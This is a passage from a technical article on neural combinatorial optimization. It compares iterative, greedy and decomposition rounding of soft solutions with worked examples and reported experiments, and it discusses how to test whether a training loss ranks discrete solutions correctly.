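The main weakness of iterative rounding is that it never revisits an entry it has rounded. Suppose a workshop needs power for a day and can rent a generator (x1 = 1), use a free grid connection (x2 = 1), or do both. Without power it loses 10. The grid alone costs nothing, and the generator alone costs 1 in rent and 1 in fuel. With both, the workshop pays only the rent of 1. If iterative rounding sets x1 = 1 first, it can't undo the rental, so the lowest cost it can reach is 1 instead of 0.

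If rounding starts from (0.5, 0.5) with the generator, the expected cost is 5 without it and 1.5 with it, so the workshop rents it. Connecting to the grid then lowers the cost from 2 to 1. The generator is now useless, but its entry is already fixed. If the grid is rounded first instead, the workshop connects to it, skips the generator and pays nothing. With n entries there are n! possible orders, far too many to try.

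### Greedy rounding

Greedy rounding uses the loss to determine the order. At each step it tries setting each entry to 0 and to 1, including entries it has already rounded. It then makes the single change that lowers the loss most, and stops when no change lowers it.

In the workshop example, the loss at (0.5, 0.5) is 3.25. The four possible changes give losses of 5 without the generator, 1.5 with the generator, 6 without the grid and 0.5 with the grid. Greedy rounding therefore connects the grid first. It then drops the generator and reaches the optimum.

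Bu and colleagues prove that for any entry-wise concave loss, greedy rounding can always reach a point where

- every entry is 0 or 1;
- the loss is no higher than at the start;
- no change to a single entry would lower the loss, so the point is a local minimum.

Iterative rounding guarantees only the first two properties. By the same inequality as before, any fractional entry can be set to at least one of the values 0 and 1 without raising the loss. Once all entries are 0 or 1, every further change must lower the loss. There are finitely many such vectors, so the process ends, and it can end only at a local minimum.

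At (1/3, 1/3) in the bridge problem, all four changes leave the loss at exactly 1/3. A program that accepts only strict improvements would stop there with a fractional answer. As long as any entry is fractional, the program must also accept changes that leave the loss the same.

The stronger guarantee takes more computation. Each step needs 2n evaluations if the program computes every loss from scratch. With 1,000 fractional entries, the program needs at least 1,000 steps, or about two million evaluations, compared with 2,000 for iterative rounding. Steps that reverse earlier choices add to this total, and the theorem does not bound their number.

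Bu and colleagues reduce the computation by calculating only how much each possible move of an entry would change the loss. When the loss is linear in each entry, moving one entry changes the loss by that entry's slope times the distance it moves, so one gradient gives all 2n changes exactly.

The three-node clique problem from the previous section has loss 2 − p_a·p_b − p_b·p_c + 3·p_a·p_c. At (p_a, p_b, p_c) = (0.5, 0.9, 0.4), the loss is 1.79 and its slopes in p_a, p_b and p_c are 0.3, −0.9 and 0.6.

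1. Moving c from 0.4 to 0 changes the loss by −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24, the largest drop available. The loss is now 1.55.
2. With c out, the slope for a is −0.9. Moving a from 0.5 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.45, to 1.10.
3. Moving b from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by another 0.1, to 1.

The result is {a, b}, one of the two largest cliques. Iterative rounding found the other, {b, c}. After each step, the program only has to update the slopes of entries that share a term with the entry that changed.

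Bu and colleagues derive formulas of this kind for facility location, coverage and several other problems. On their test data, the formulas made greedy rounding about 180 to 1,230 times faster. In the slowest case, the time fell from 10,196 seconds to 11.

But the local-minimum guarantee may not rule out even the worst valid solution. Suppose the task is to open exactly k sites, and β is larger than the cost of every valid choice. Opening or closing a single site then breaks the constraint and raises the loss, so every valid selection is a local minimum. Improving a selection requires swapping an open site for a closed one, which changes two entries at once. The guarantee is more useful for cliques, because adding or removing a single node can give another clique.

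### Decomposition into valid choices

The rules so far build one answer entry by entry. In their 2025 paper on constraints, Karalias and colleagues instead write the soft solution as a weighted average of several complete, valid answers. They compute the true objective value of each answer and return the one with the lowest value. They use the weighted average of these values as the training loss.

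If the task is to choose exactly k items, the soft entries must add up to k, and the procedure is as follows.

1. Take the k highest entries as a valid set.
2. Give this set a weight equal to the smaller of two numbers: the lowest entry inside the set, and 1 minus the highest entry outside it.
3. Subtract that weight from each entry in the set. Divide all entries by 1 minus the weight, so that they again add up to k.
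4. Repeat with the new entries until they are all 0 or 1.

For example, suppose we must open two of four sites and the soft solution is (0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1). Sites 1 and 2 have the highest entries, and that pair gets a weight of 0.6. Subtracting it and dividing by the remaining weight of 0.4 leaves (0.75, 0, 1, 0.25). Sites 1 and 3 are now highest, and they get 0.75 of the remaining 0.4, which is 0.3. The same step then leaves (0, 0, 1, 1), so sites 3 and 4 get the last 0.1.

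| Sites opened | Weight | Cost (made up for illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.1 | 12 |
| Weighted average | | 9.3 |

The rule opens sites 1 and 3, at a cost of 7. It picks the lowest-cost answer in its list, so it guarantees only a cost no higher than the list's weighted average. If the pair of sites 2 and 3 cost only 5 but wasn't in the list, the rule would miss it. The weighted average also differs from the expected cost under independent draws, so a guarantee relative to one of these losses doesn't carry over to the other.

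For this constraint, the procedure ends after at most n rounds. Each round forms a set from the k highest entries, and each set in the list needs one evaluation of the true cost. Giving each set only a fraction of its allowed weight produces a longer list. The fastest version in Karalias and colleagues' main experiments builds 50 sets at each of nine such fractions.

Other constraints need a fast way to find the valid choice with the highest total weight. One exists for spanning trees, which connect all the nodes of a graph without forming a loop. For independent sets, finding that choice is NP-hard. Karalias and colleagues therefore use a looser description of the valid region, which can produce entries of one half that are not valid choices. They either penalize these entries in the loss or add further constraints.

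### The bridge under each rule

In the opening example, a gradient step moved the soft solution from (0.1, 0.4) to (0.14, 0.26) and lowered the loss from 0.38 to 0.2908. The table shows how each rule rounds the two points.

| Rule | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at one half | 0 | 0 |
| Iterative rounding, order 1, 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Iterative rounding, order 2, 1 | 0 | 0 |
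| Greedy rounding | 0 | 0 |
| Decomposition | −1 | −1 |
| Chance that 50 samples include the optimum | 0.870 | 0.843 |

From (0.1, 0.4), greedy rounding first sets entry 2 to 0, because that gives the lowest loss of the four possible changes, 0.1. It then sets entry 1 to 0 and reaches (0, 0). This is a local minimum, since building either half alone would raise the loss to 1, so greedy rounding stops there. Iterative rounding in the order 1, 2 starts with a change that lowers the loss only to 0.2, but it ends at the optimum. Greedy rounding has the stronger guarantee, but it can still give a worse result than iterative rounding in a lucky order, because the best single change may lead away from the best answer.

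Decomposition finds the optimum from both points, partly because of how the problem is written. With no constraint, its first candidate includes every item with a positive entry, and here the best choice happens to be building everything. If we redefined the second decision as *leaving out* the second half, the first soft solution would become (0.1, 0.6) and the optimum would become (1,0). The candidates would then be (1,1), (0,1) and (0,0), so decomposition would miss the optimum. The other rules give the same results under either wording.

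With sampling, whether the gradient step helps depends on the number of draws. The step lowers the expected cost of a single draw, which is the loss itself, and lowers the expected cost of the best of four draws from −0.120 to −0.126. But it raises the expected cost of the best of five from −0.172 to −0.165, and does the same for every larger number of draws. The step reduces the chance of building half a bridge, which helps when there are few draws. It also reduces the chance of hitting the optimum, which matters more when there are many.

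### Experiments that change the rule

In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared sampling with iterative rounding on problems small enough to solve exactly by brute force. Two of the problems used a grid of 16 nodes and 24 edges. Each node carried a picture of a two-digit number, assembled from handwritten digits, and each edge's weight was the product of the numbers at its two ends. In *edge covering*, the solver must choose edges with a low total weight so that every node touches at least one chosen edge, while *node matching* requires every node to touch exactly one. The solver received only the pictures, so a separate network first learned to predict the total weight from 100,000 random examples. The tests used 500 new grids.

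The third problem was the approximate-computing task from the previous section, in which imprecise units replace some of 15 arithmetic operations. Wang and colleagues required at least 3, 5 or 8 imprecise units, each with a 10 percent error, and measured the relative error of the final output. Lower values are better in every column.

| Cost model, training and inference | Edge covering | Node matching | 3 units | 5 units | 8 units |
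|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, sampled | 51.29 | 426.97 | 7.68 | 10.15 | 12.83 |
| Gumbel-softmax, sampled | 63.36 | almost never valid | 4.87 | 8.03 | 12.65 |
| Gumbel-softmax, rounded | 46.91 | 429.39 | 3.24 | 5.86 | 10.62 |
| Unconstrained, trained directly, rounded | 68.52 | 429.12 | 3.62 | 6.20 | 11.12 |
| Entry-wise concave, rounded | 49.59 | 422.47 | 3.18 | 5.13 | 10.17 |
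| Affine, rounded | 44.55 | 418.96 | 3.10 | 5.38 | 10.04 |
| Best possible | 42.69 | 416.01 | 2.77 | 4.74 | 8.56 |

The two Gumbel-softmax rows differ only in whether the final answer comes from sampling or rounding. On edge covering, sampling gave a result 48 percent above the optimum, and rounding cut this to 10 percent. The 120 draws used for sampling also took about 2.5 times as long as rounding.

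Node matching shows how constraints hurt sampling. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.7 to each of the 8 edges in a good matching and 0.15 to each of the other 16. Drawing each edge independently produces exactly that matching only 0.4 percent of the time, even though the prediction looks fairly confident. Unlike independent sampling, rounding can take earlier choices into account at each step.

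The Gumbel-softmax models were not required to be concave, so the rounding guarantee did not cover them. Rounding still beat sampling in every case. On edge covering, the rounded Gumbel-softmax model also beat the concave model, which the guarantee does cover. These problems have at most 24 decisions, so the results are weak evidence of how the rules compare on large problems.

Bu and colleagues compared greedy and iterative rounding on much larger instances of facility location and maximum coverage, using the same kind of loss for both. Facility-location costs here use squared distances, and coverage scores are the total weight of the covered items. The figures for greedy rounding come from their fastest version, which rounds each instance once.

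| Data | Iterative rounding | Greedy rounding |
|---|---|---|
| **Facility location (lower is better)** | | |
| Random, 500 sites | 2.65 | 2.51 |
| Random, 800 sites | 2.67 | 2.38 |
| Starbucks branches | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| McDonald's branches | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Subway branches | 1.96 | 1.86 |
| **Maximum coverage (higher is better)** | | |
| Random, 500 sets | 42,820 | 44,623 |
| Random, 1,000 sets | 84,398 | 89,131 |
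| Twitch | 16,094 | 33,828 |
| Railway | 7,305 | 7,607 |

Greedy rounding did better than iterative rounding on all nine datasets, usually by 4 to 11 percent. It took at most about 10 seconds, while iterative rounding took 52 to 210. It was faster because of the incremental formulas; the greedy rule itself needs more evaluations. On Twitch, greedy rounding covered twice as much, but the gain may come from the starting point. Karalias and colleagues report that Bu and colleagues' code starts greedy rounding from all zeros on that dataset and ignores the trained network.

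The 2025 experiments of Karalias and colleagues allow a rough comparison between decomposition and greedy rounding. When the task was to choose 50 of 500 random sets, their fastest version of decomposition covered a weight of 41,248, compared with 44,209 for the fastest greedy rounding. When it was to choose 100 of 1,000, the weights were 81,357 and 88,473. The two methods use different networks and losses, so the gap isn't due to the rounding rule alone. When Karalias and colleagues added a long search that swaps items in and out of the answer, their results rose to 44,867 and 88,796.

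### Search that hides a weak network

If a solver runs a strong enough search after its network, it can score well even when the network has learned nothing useful, because such a search finds a good answer from almost any starting point. Le and Weber (2026) write in *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* that the reliability of neural solvers "remains debated", and this kind of search makes the debate harder to settle.

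A simple control is to run the same search for the same time, starting from random or constant values instead of the network's output. The difference between the two results is the network's contribution.

Karalias and colleagues ran this control on the greedy rounding of Bu and colleagues. The table gives the covered weight, where higher is better. The longer versions try many starting points and keep the best result.

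| Starting values | 50 of 500 sets | 100 of 1,000 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, short run | 44,209 | 88,473 |
| Random, short run | 44,238 | 88,550 |
| All zeros, short run | 44,312 | 88,694 |
| Trained network, long run | 44,907 | 89,408 |
| Random, long run | 44,924 | 89,387 |

For runs of the same length, the results differ by less than 0.3 percent, and in the short runs the trained network does worst of the three. Karalias and colleagues therefore classify the method as non-learning.

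The result for zeros arises because greedy rounding starts with no sets chosen and repeatedly adds the one that covers the most new weight. This is essentially the ordinary greedy algorithm for maximum coverage, which scored 88,685 on the larger instances. That algorithm always covers at least 63 percent of the best possible weight, and usually far more, so a network has little room to improve on it.

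On Twitch, greedy rounding did much worse from the trained network's output than from zeros, averaging 574 instead of 30,526 when choosing 50 streamers. The network had trained on random graphs, which look quite different from social networks, and Karalias and colleagues also blame its architecture. Greedy rounding's guarantee does not prevent such a result, because with a fixed number of choices even a very poor selection can be a local minimum.

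Bu and colleagues had already noticed part of this. They write that training helps less when the test data come from a different source, and that rounding random probabilities sometimes works well. They make a similar point about CardNN, which can continue optimizing on each test instance. On Twitch, the simplest version of CardNN scored 33,836 with this extra optimization and 246 without it, so a reader who saw only the first score could wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

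The control was run only on maximum coverage, where the greedy algorithm is unusually strong. On facility location, Bu and colleagues' fastest version found solutions with costs 6 to 15 percent lower than those of an ordinary greedy algorithm. Something beyond greedy selection helped there, but without the same control we can't tell whether it was the network.

The network clearly mattered in other tests. Karalias and colleagues ran a similar control on their own method, using a version of maximum cut in which one side must contain exactly k nodes. On random graphs with about 75 nodes and k = 15, decomposing a random soft solution scored 0.753, where higher is better. Direct gradient descent on the soft solution raised the score to 0.833, and a network trained on other graphs reached 0.899. Decomposition searches very little, so it can't make up for a poor starting point. However, a plain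 greedy algorithm beat all three, scoring 0.985 on the same graphs.

Karalias and colleagues also tested how the network's contribution changes with the amount of search. After decomposition, the longer versions of their method improve the answer by swapping in items from a pool of the network's candidates. The test kept the same starting answer but replaced the pool with random items. When choosing 50 of 500 sets, a brief search improved the answer by 2.11 percent with the network's candidates and 0.43 percent with random ones. A longer search improved it by 3.89 and 2.39 percent. Random candidates achieved a fifth of the improvement in the brief search and three fifths in the longer one. With 1,000 sets, they achieved nearly three quarters in both.

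A conventional solver can also start from a network's answer. Karalias and colleagues passed theirs to Gurobi, a commercial program for exact optimization. On the 500-set problem, Gurobi then reached 45,090 in 25 seconds, while without the network's answer it reached 44,881 in 120 seconds. But the network's answer was worth only 41,248, and the ordinary greedy algorithm reaches 44,598 in about a tenth of a second. A fairer test of the network would also run Gurobi from the greedy answer.

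## Testing whether the loss ranks solutions correctly

In the bridge example, the soft solution with the lower loss rounds to the worse decision. Two soft solutions form a *discordant pair* when the smooth loss and the rounded cost rank them in opposite orders. Gradient descent uses only the smooth loss to compare soft solutions, so the share of discordant pairs measures how often that comparison is wrong. Counting them requires only a collection of soft solutions and a rounding rule.

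### The experiment of Bu and Shin

Bu and Shin counted discordant pairs, which they call "bad" pairs, on a deliberately simple problem with 50 yes-or-no decisions and no constraints. The cost of a choice x is

f(x) = sum over all i and j of a_ij·x_i·x_j,

where the 2,500 coefficients a_ij are independent draws from a normal distribution. A coefficient counts only when decisions i and j are both 1, so every decision interacts with every other.

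Each trial compared the smooth loss of 100 soft solutions with their cost after rounding. Every entry was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each solution was rounded twice, once with iterative rounding and once with greedy rounding. The 100 solutions form 4,950 pairs. The table gives the number of discordant pairs in five trials and the highest rank correlation each count allows.

| Trial | Iterative: discordant pairs | Highest possible τ | Greedy: discordant pairs | Highest possible τ |
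|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,968 (39.8%) | 0.20 | 1,958 (39.6%) | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1,826 (36.9%) | 0.26 | 2,252 (45.5%) | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1,957 (39.5%) | 0.21 | 2,299 (46.4%) | 0.07 |
| 4 | 2,094 (42.3%) | 0.15 | 1,974 (39.9%) | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1,549 (31.3%) | 0.37 | 1,321 (26.7%) | 0.47 |
| Average | 1,878.8 (38.0%) | 0.24 | 1,960.8 (39.6%) | 0.21 |

If the loss were unrelated to the rounded cost, and no two rounded costs were equal, about half of the pairs would be discordant. So the loss ranked solutions better than chance, but not by much.

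τ is Kendall's rank correlation. Weisstein defines it in *Kendall Tau* as the number of pairs in the same order (concordant pairs) minus the number in opposite orders (discordant pairs), divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. With 38 percent of pairs discordant and 62 percent concordant, τ is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. Any ties would reduce the 62 percent, so 0.24 is an upper limit.

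If the loss and the rounded cost follow a joint normal distribution, the average τ is (2/π)·arcsin ρ, where ρ is their ordinary correlation. A τ of 0.24 then corresponds to a ρ of about 0.37, so the loss would account for about 14 percent (ρ²) of the variation in rounded cost. This is more than the 4 percent *CADO* reports for solvers that learn by imitation.

### How much the 38 percent can bear

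The 4,950 pairs are far from independent, because each soft solution appears in 99 of them. For two unrelated rankings of 100 items, the formula in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* gives τ a standard deviation of 0.068. This equals 3.4 percentage points in the share of discordant pairs, compared with only 0.7 for 4,950 independent coin flips. Chance alone could therefore produce the greedy results in trials 2 and 3.

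The averages over five trials are more reliable. Under pure chance the average would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and both averages are more than 10 points below 50. But five trials give only a rough estimate. A 95 percent confidence interval based on the spread between trials runs from about 33 to 43 percent for iterative rounding and from about 30 to 49 percent for greedy rounding. The experiment also doesn't show which rule agrees better with the loss, because greedy rounding had more discordant pairs in two trials and fewer in three.

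Bu and Shin count a pair as discordant only when the two orders are strictly opposite, so a pair with tied rounded costs counts as concordant. Such ties can easily occur, because greedy rounding stops at local minima and two different starts can reach the same one. If 10 percent of pairs were tied, a random order would make 45 percent of all pairs discordant, and trials 2 and 3 would be at chance level. The published counts don't separate ties from concordant pairs.

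The most important limitation is that the soft solutions are random rather than produced by gradient descent, which makes them unusual starting points for rounding. Most of their entries are far from both 0 and 1, so rounding still determines much of the final solution. A rough calculation for this problem suggests that iterative rounding lowers the loss by about 125 on average, whereas the starting losses have a standard deviation of only about 11. For entry-wise concave losses, the rounded cost is guaranteed not to exceed the starting loss, but with more than 100 units of slack, this guarantee puts almost no constraint on the order of the rounded costs.

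I would not expect the 38 percent figure to carry over to an actual training run, but it's hard to say in which direction it would be off. Training tends to push entries toward 0 or 1, so rounding changes them less. Two soft solutions that have reached local minima made of zeros and ones can't be discordant, since their loss equals their cost and neither rule changes them. Training can also lower the loss by far more than 11 units, and large differences in loss are easier to rank correctly. Under the normal approximation above, pairs whose losses differ by three standard deviations would be discordant about 20 percent of the time. But the rate would be close to 50 percent for pairs with almost the same loss, which is often the case for neighboring checkpoints late in training.

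In the terms that pair an entry with itself, the printed loss also has p_i² where the exact expected cost has p_i. The loss and the expected cost therefore differ by the sum of a_ii·p_i·(1 − p_i) over 50 entries. Across random soft solutions, this difference has a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with 11 for the loss, and it reorders about 1.5 percent of pairs of solutions.

If the experiment used the formula as printed, the iterative results would barely change. The iterative rule compares an entry at 0 with the same entry at 1, where p_i and p_i² are equal, so its choices are the same under either formula. Only the ranking by loss would change, moving the discordant share by at most 1.5 points. Greedy rounding could be affected more because it compares moves that start from fractional values. It could leave an entry at a fraction, as it would with the loss 2p² − p at p = 1/4.

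### Good rankings and bad choices

Even if you count the discordant pairs perfectly, you still don't know whether the solution with the lowest loss is a good one. *PruneShift* (Ye and Zhang, 2026) shows how different these two questions can be. It studies structured pruning, which shrinks a neural network by deleting whole parts, such as attention heads. A vector of zeros and ones, called a mask, records which parts to delete. Testing every mask would take too long, so pruning methods minimize a score that is faster to compute.

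Their proof uses a simple construction. Suppose there are 100 masks. The best has a true cost of 0, the second best has a cost of M, and all the others cost more than M. The score ranks everything correctly except that it swaps the top two. Only one of the 4,950 pairs is discordant, so τ is 0.9996. But minimizing the score selects the mask with cost M, and M can be as large as we like.

A score can also order the masks poorly overall and still select the best one. If it puts the best of 100 masks first and orders the other 99 at random, about 49 percent of pairs would be discordant.

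Ye and Zhang's scores are wrong because they predict the cost of a discrete choice badly. A relaxation is exact at zeros and ones, and its errors come from rounding. The argument about rankings applies to both because it concerns any two lists of numbers. It suggests reporting the *selection regret* alongside the discordant share. Selection regret is the rounded cost of the lowest-loss solution minus the lowest rounded cost among all the solutions compared.

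Their experiments are also relevant to the use of random points. In one, they varied how much weight a validation sample gave to the masks that would later compete for selection. Less weight was associated with larger errors and worse choices in all 16 comparisons they had specified in advance. In another, a pruning method's score was more accurate near the masks the method selected than on a broad sample in 68 of 75 comparisons. Yet when they tested the selected masks against fixed alternatives on new data, 24 of 25 comparisons were inconclusive and one favored the alternative. So it makes sense to test a loss on the solutions that training reaches, and then to check the chosen solution directly.

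### Counting pairs in a training run

For a particular problem and training method, the test could go like this:

1. Save the soft solution at regular intervals during training, including the one before the first step.
2. Round every saved solution on the same instance, using the rule, order and amount of search planned for the final answer. Give invalid answers a cost above every valid one.
3. Count concordant, discordant and tied pairs separately, and compute the selection regret.
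4. Round an equal number of random soft solutions in the same way, as a control.
5. Keep the checkpoint with the lowest rounded cost.

The bridge problem is small enough to show all of this. Here is the whole training run, rounded in the order 1, 2.

| Gradient steps | Soft solution | Loss | Rounded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.38 | −1 |
| 1 | (0.14, 0.26) | 0.2908 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.096, 0.144) | 0.1985 | 0 |
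| 3 | (0, 0.0016) | 0.0016 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Of the ten pairs, four are discordant, six are tied and none is concordant. The loss ranked no pair correctly, yet the discordant share is only 40 percent, which looks slightly better than chance. This is why step 3 counts ties separately. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives two versions of Kendall's coefficient that treat ties differently. Both start with the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, which is −4 here. τ-a divides this by the total number of pairs, giving −0.4. τ-b divides it by the square root of the product of the number of pairs not tied in the first ranking and the number not tied in the second, giving −4/√(10·4), or about −0.63.

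The last checkpoint has the lowest loss, but its rounded solution has a cost of 0. The lowest rounded cost is −1, at the start of training, so choosing by loss gives a selection regret of 1. Choosing the checkpoint by its rounded cost finds the optimum.

This doesn't show that training was useful. A uniformly random soft solution rounds to the optimum whenever p2 is above 1/3, so at least one of five random solutions will round to it 99.6 percent of the time. Keeping the best of many rounded answers is a form of search, so the control needs as many attempts as there are checkpoints.

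Pooling checkpoints from several instances before counting pairs can make a useless loss look good. Suppose we save 50 checkpoints on each of two instances, and every loss on the larger instance exceeds every loss on the smaller, as does every cost. The 2,500 pairs that mix the instances are then all concordant. If the loss ranks checkpoints within each instance at random, only about 25 percent of all pairs are discordant, and τ is about 0.5. Computing τ within each instance and then averaging avoids this. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) similarly notes that Kendall's coefficient can stay high for a mixed group of models trained in different ways, even when the measure fails within part of the group.

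The usual significance test is also unreliable for checkpoints from one run, because each checkpoint is a small change from the one before. For the extreme case of two independent random walks, *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) proves that the probability of Kendall's usual test reporting a relationship that isn't there approaches 1 as the walks get longer. Weisstein gives the limiting variance of τ as about 0.108, which means a standard deviation of 16 percentage points in the discordant share, and saving more checkpoints doesn't reduce it. Training curves aren't pure random walks, but it is still safer to repeat the run from several independent starts and treat each run as one observation.

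The test has to use the rounding rule planned for actual use, because changing the rule can reverse a ranking. *Stabilized Best-of-$K$ Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) compares two ways of training a network to build short routes. When the network always took its most probable next step, from many starting points, the existing method, Leader Reward, had a slightly shorter average route length than the new method, 7.7662 against 7.7669. When the network drew eight routes at random and kept the shortest, the new method had the shorter average, 7.7944 against 7.8136, and it was ahead in all three training runs. The first difference is tiny, but a developer who relied on it and planned to use random draws would have picked the wrong network.

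### Selecting a checkpoint for new instances

When a solver trains a fresh network on each instance, it is safe to select the checkpoint with the lowest rounded cost. The rounded cost is the true cost of the answer, so the selected checkpoint can't give a worse answer than the last one. The only drawback is the extra computing time. With 1,000 decisions, iteratively rounding 50 checkpoints takes 100,000 evaluations of the loss.

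A checkpoint can do well on a few instances by luck, so for a network meant for new instances, one would choose the checkpoint on one set of instances and measure its performance on another. In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) found that an alternative way of making discrete choices often seemed to beat the standard one when the same data was used for selection and evaluation, but the advantage disappeared on separate data.

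A bound of the kind Ye and Zhang use shows how many instances a guarantee takes. Suppose costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and we compare K checkpoints on m independent instances. With 95 percent probability, the checkpoint with the lowest average cost is worse than the truly best one by at most

2·√(ln(2K/0.05) / (2m)).

For 50 checkpoints and 1,000 instances, the bound is about 0.12, or 12 percent of the range of costs. The actual loss from a wrong pick is usually smaller, because the bound covers the worst case. But it suggests that small differences between checkpoints on a few dozen instances are weak evidence that one is better.

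Choosing checkpoints by the quality of their final answers can also change which training method appears to use less energy. *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers* (2026) follows saved checkpoints of networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. A graph neural network first met a 5 percent quality tolerance at epoch 40, after using 279 watt-hours, while a competing model needed 60 epochs and 393 watt-hours. Over the full 200 epochs, however, the graph network used more energy than the competing model. These figures exclude the energy needed to round the checkpoints' outputs and compare them, which a fair account of early stopping would have to include.

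### Splitting the error into parts

Once a test turns up bad decisions, the next step is to find out where they come from. Gerlach gives an exact way to divide up the error. It was written for networks of logic gates, where the costs are average losses over a data set, but the same arithmetic works for a single optimization problem. It uses four numbers:

- L, the smooth loss of the trained soft solution;
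- L_min, the lowest smooth loss that any soft solution can have;
- f_round, the cost of the rounded answer;
- f_min, the lowest cost of any discrete answer.

The *discrete optimality gap* is f_round − f_min, the amount by which the final answer falls short of the best one. It is the sum of three parts:

f_round − f_min = (L − L_min) + (L_min − f_min) + (f_round − L).

The training shortfall, L − L_min, is zero if training found the minimum of the loss and positive otherwise. The relaxation difference, L_min − f_min, can't be positive because the soft solutions include all the discrete ones, and it is zero for a multilinear relaxation. The *discretization gap*, f_round − L, is the change that rounding makes. It can have either sign, but it is never positive with an entry-wise concave loss and iterative rounding.

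The table applies this to cases from the earlier sections. The last row is the single decision with f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and the loss 2p² − p.

| Soft solution and rounding rule | Training shortfall | Relaxation difference | Discretization gap | Discrete optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, (0.1, 0.4), iterative | 1.38 | 0 | −1.38 | 0 |
| Bridge, (0.14, 0.26), iterative | 1.2908 | 0 | −0.2908 | 1 |
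| Bridge, (0, 0), iterative | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bridge, (0.6, 0.4), threshold at one half | 1.28 | 0 | 0.72 | 2 |
| Single decision, p = 1/4, iterative | 0 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

The first two rows show the gradient step that made the bridge decision worse. The step reduced the training shortfall, and so the loss, by 0.0892. But it also reduced the gain from rounding by 1.0892, from 1.38 to 0.2908, so the decision became worse by exactly 1. In general, a lower loss gives a worse decision whenever the gain from rounding shrinks by more than the loss does.

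After the step, rounding still lowers the loss, from 0.2908 to 0, but the resulting decision is bad. By the end of training, the discretization gap is zero, so the soft solution and the discrete answer agree, but the answer is still 1 worse than the optimum. Someone watching only this gap would see it move steadily toward zero and might mistake that for progress. For the single decision, by contrast, rounding raises the loss but gives the best possible answer.

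For a multilinear relaxation with iterative rounding, any error in the final decision must come from a training shortfall that rounding didn't make up. Better training can remove this error, but a different rounding rule can also do so. From (0.14, 0.26), the decomposition rule finds the optimum, which makes the discretization gap −1.2908 and the total 0. Likewise, replacing the threshold with iterative rounding avoids the poor result at (0.6, 0.4). The split measures the size of each part but doesn't show which is easiest to change.

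The training shortfall may be very hard to close even when the relaxation difference is zero, as in Le and Ngo's landmark problem. Their use of straight-through training complicates this further because its updates need not follow the gradient of either the relaxed objective or the expected discrete objective.

### When the cost is a learned model

If a trained network stands in for the true cost, the rounded answer has both a predicted and a true cost, and the difference between them is one more part. The approximate-computing results of Wang and colleagues, given earlier, are enough to calculate this difference. The first column below compares the loss with the best true cost, 5.36, and combines the training shortfall with the relaxation difference.

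| Cost model and training | Loss before rounding minus best true cost | Change during rounding | True cost minus predicted cost | Total excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, trained directly | −0.95 | 4.90 | −2.33 | 1.62 |
| Unconstrained, Gumbel-softmax | −1.13 | 3.04 | −0.70 | 1.21 |
| Entry-wise concave | 1.39 | −1.53 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Affine | 1.31 | −1.48 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Both unconstrained models reached losses below the lowest true cost any discrete choice can achieve, and rounding then more than erased this apparent advantage. For the concave and affine models, rounding lowered the loss to slightly below 5.36. Almost all of their remaining excess cost therefore comes from predictions that were too low for the choices they selected. More training on the same loss would do little to reduce this excess, but a more accurate cost model might help.

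On large problems f_min is unknown, so the full split can't be computed. The discretization gap always can, because it needs only the loss and the rounded cost. For the rest of the split, one can run the test on instances small enough for an exact solver, or replace f_min with the best answer any method has found. Ye and Zhang prove the corresponding fact for masks, that the shortfall against a limited set of alternatives can't exceed the shortfall against all of them. A better answer from another solver therefore proves the decision was suboptimal, but matching the best known answer doesn't prove it was optimal.

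## Training for the procedure used at test time

In the bridge example, training lowered the average cost of a random draw, but the answer came from iterative rounding. One way to remove this mismatch is to make the training loss depend on what the test procedure returns. It is hard to keep a useful slope in such a loss, because the rounded cost is flat except where it jumps.

### Rounding inside the loss

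Bu and Shin tried the most direct remedy, rounding the soft solution during training and computing the loss on the result. To keep a slope in the loss, they replaced each hard choice with a softmax, which turns a set of scores into weights that add up to 1.

For iterative rounding, let L0 and L1 be the losses with the current entry at 0 and at 1. Instead of taking the value with the lower loss, the soft version sets the entry to

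q = 1 / (1 + exp((L1 − L0)/T)),

where T is the temperature. If L1 is lower, q is above one half, and as T shrinks q approaches 1. The program treats every entry this way in order, then evaluates the smooth loss at the new values, and training lowers that number. For greedy rounding, the softmax runs over all 2n possible changes instead of the two values of one entry.

In the bridge problem, L1 − L0 is 1 − 3·p2 for entry 1 and 1 − 3·q1 for entry 2. The new loss, F(q1, q2), depends only on p2 because the rule overwrites p1 before using it. The table compares the two soft solutions from the opening example, where the plain loss is lower for the wrong one.

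| Temperature | Loss at (0.1, 0.4) | Loss at (0.14, 0.26) | Slope in p2 at (0.14, 0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, no rounding | 0.38 | 0.291 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.241 | 0.247 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.123 | 0.249 | −0.74 |
| 0.1 | −0.762 | 0.100 | 2.74 |
| 0.01 | −1.000 | 0.000 | 0.00000008 |

Every temperature ranks the two points correctly, but descent from the worse point doesn't always reach the better one. At temperature 1 the slope is negative, so descent raises p2 past 1/3, where rounding gives the optimum. At temperature 10 the slope is also negative, but 17 times weaker. At 0.1 the slope points the wrong way because the loss climbs to about 0.34 just before p2 reaches 1/3 and then drops, so descent from 0.26 moves back toward building nothing. At 0.01 the slope is almost zero.

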